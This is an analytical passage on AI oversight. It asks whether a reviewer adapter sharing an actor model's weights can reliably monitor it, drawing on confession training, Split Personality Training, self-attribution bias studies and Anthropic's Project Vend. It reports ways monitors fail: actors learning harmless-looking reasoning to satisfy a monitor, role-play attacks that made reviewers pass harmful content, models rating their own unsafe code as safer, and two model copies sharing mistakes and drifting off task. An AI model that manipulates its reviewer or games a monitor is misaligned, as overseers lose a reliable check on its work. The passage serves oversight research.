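Callosotomy stops callosal traffic in both directions, whereas a reviewer has to read the actor without the actor reading or controlling the review.

A transformer provides half of this arrangement automatically, because a review written after an answer can draw on the answer but cannot change it. Deleting the review from the context also keeps it from influencing later answers. Neither protection requires an adapter, and a developer could delete a confession in the same way.

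The actor uses the parameters W, and the reviewer uses W + Δ, where Δ is the adapter's contribution. Training the reviewer changes only Δ, so the actor stays the same. In confession training, by contrast, learning to confess changes parameters that the model also uses to answer. This could make its answers more honest or less useful, but Barak and colleagues measured the effect on confessions, not on the answers.

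The reviewer does not have the same protection, because training the actor changes W, which the reviewer also uses. Developers would therefore need to test the reviewer again after every update to the model. They could also undo the separation by using the reviewer's verdicts to train the actor. The actor might then learn to write answers that pass review, as models have learned to write harmless-looking reasoning when a monitor's assessment affected their reward.

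The actor's text can also influence the verdict. Dietz and colleagues used an automated tool to search for conversations in which a model produced harmful content and the reviewer passed it. In 30 attempts aimed only at the actor, the reviewer never failed. When the tool targeted the reviewer directly, it succeeded after an average of four attempts, usually with a role-play about hypnosis. When the review instruction included a sentence about being manipulated, all 50 further attempts on a Qwen model failed, but the added sentence made no difference for Gemma.

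In these attacks the tool, playing the user, did the manipulating. An actor could try the same thing in its answer to win approval, since the reviewer has to read it. Hiding the answer from the reviewer would block the manipulation but also remove the evidence. The third condition, that no other route carries the actor's influence, therefore fails even though the actor cannot read the review.

The second condition holds only for the actor, which works perfectly without the reviewer. The reviewer is an adapter that cannot read or write anything by itself, because it depends on the actor for nearly all of its abilities. After callosotomy, by contrast, each hemisphere keeps its own tissue.

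### Blind spots in common

A reviewer that shares the actor's weights also shares its abilities and weaknesses. It may be able to reveal information that is encoded in the weights but that the actor hides. However, if the weights encode something false, the actor will act on it and the reviewer will probably miss the error.

The reviewers in Split Personality Training generalised well to most unfamiliar problems, but they had trouble detecting made-up statistics unless the training examples included them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can invent a number without representing it as false, which would leave the reviewer with nothing to report. Similarly, Barak and colleagues found that models confess less reliably when they have misunderstood a task than when they have broken a rule on purpose.

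A reporting adapter can also learn to treat a model's existing behaviours as normal. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours after training the adapter, the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the model already had the behaviours before the adapter was trained, these figures fell to 8% and 10%.

A reviewer can miss many more errors when it shares the actor's mistakes. Suppose an actor makes 100 errors, and a reviewer whose own errors are unrelated misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. If 40 of the 100 instead come from a false belief that both share, the reviewer misses those 40 and 10% of the other 60, so 46 get through.

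A reviewer that is a different model may still share the actor's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or basic design, which is a reason to choose a reviewer that differs in both. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging which of two answers is better were about as likely to share errors across providers as within one. The tasks differed, so both findings may be correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

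The result of a review can depend on the context in which it happens, even when the parameters are identical. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate computer code and other actions, presented either in a new conversation as something the user had supplied or as part of the model's own earlier turn. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and merely telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

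In one test, models rated pieces of code that either passed or failed a set of checks. In a new conversation, they rated a passing piece above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated code from their previous turn, and to 89% when they wrote and rated the code in the same turn. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code that they had written after reading malicious instructions.

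Both confessions and Split Personality Training place the review directly after the model's own answer, where this bias should be strongest. Training can evidently overcome much of it, since the trained reviewers caught nearly all the planted habits. But developers should compare such a reviewer with the same model reading the answer in a new conversation. The model would not have access to the actor's internal states there, but so far there is little evidence that reviewers benefit from having them.

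### A manager made from the same model

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), two copies of one model worked in separate conversations. One, Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic added the other, Seymour Cash, as its manager, to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. They exchanged messages on Slack but had no access to each other's internal states.

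The results are not very encouraging for the LessWrong proposal to add a second reasoning core. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price of a sale. The manager approved nearly nine in ten requests to treat customers leniently and rejected more than 100. The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager.

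The two copies also made the same mistakes. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of January onions in advance, both were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights the two sent each other increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of discussing the shop.

Anthropic attributes the shared blind spots to the shared underlying model, which is plausible but hard to separate from other causes. Nobody had trained the manager to review, and it also had sales targets to meet. The copies could persuade each other, since messages went both ways. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during this period, and it did not run an otherwise identical shop with a manager based on a different model.

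A third agent, which designed and sold merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic partly credits a clear separation of roles, but this agent took over part of the work and did not check anyone else's. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. This checked Claudius's guesses against information from outside the model, which a second copy's opinion could not provide.
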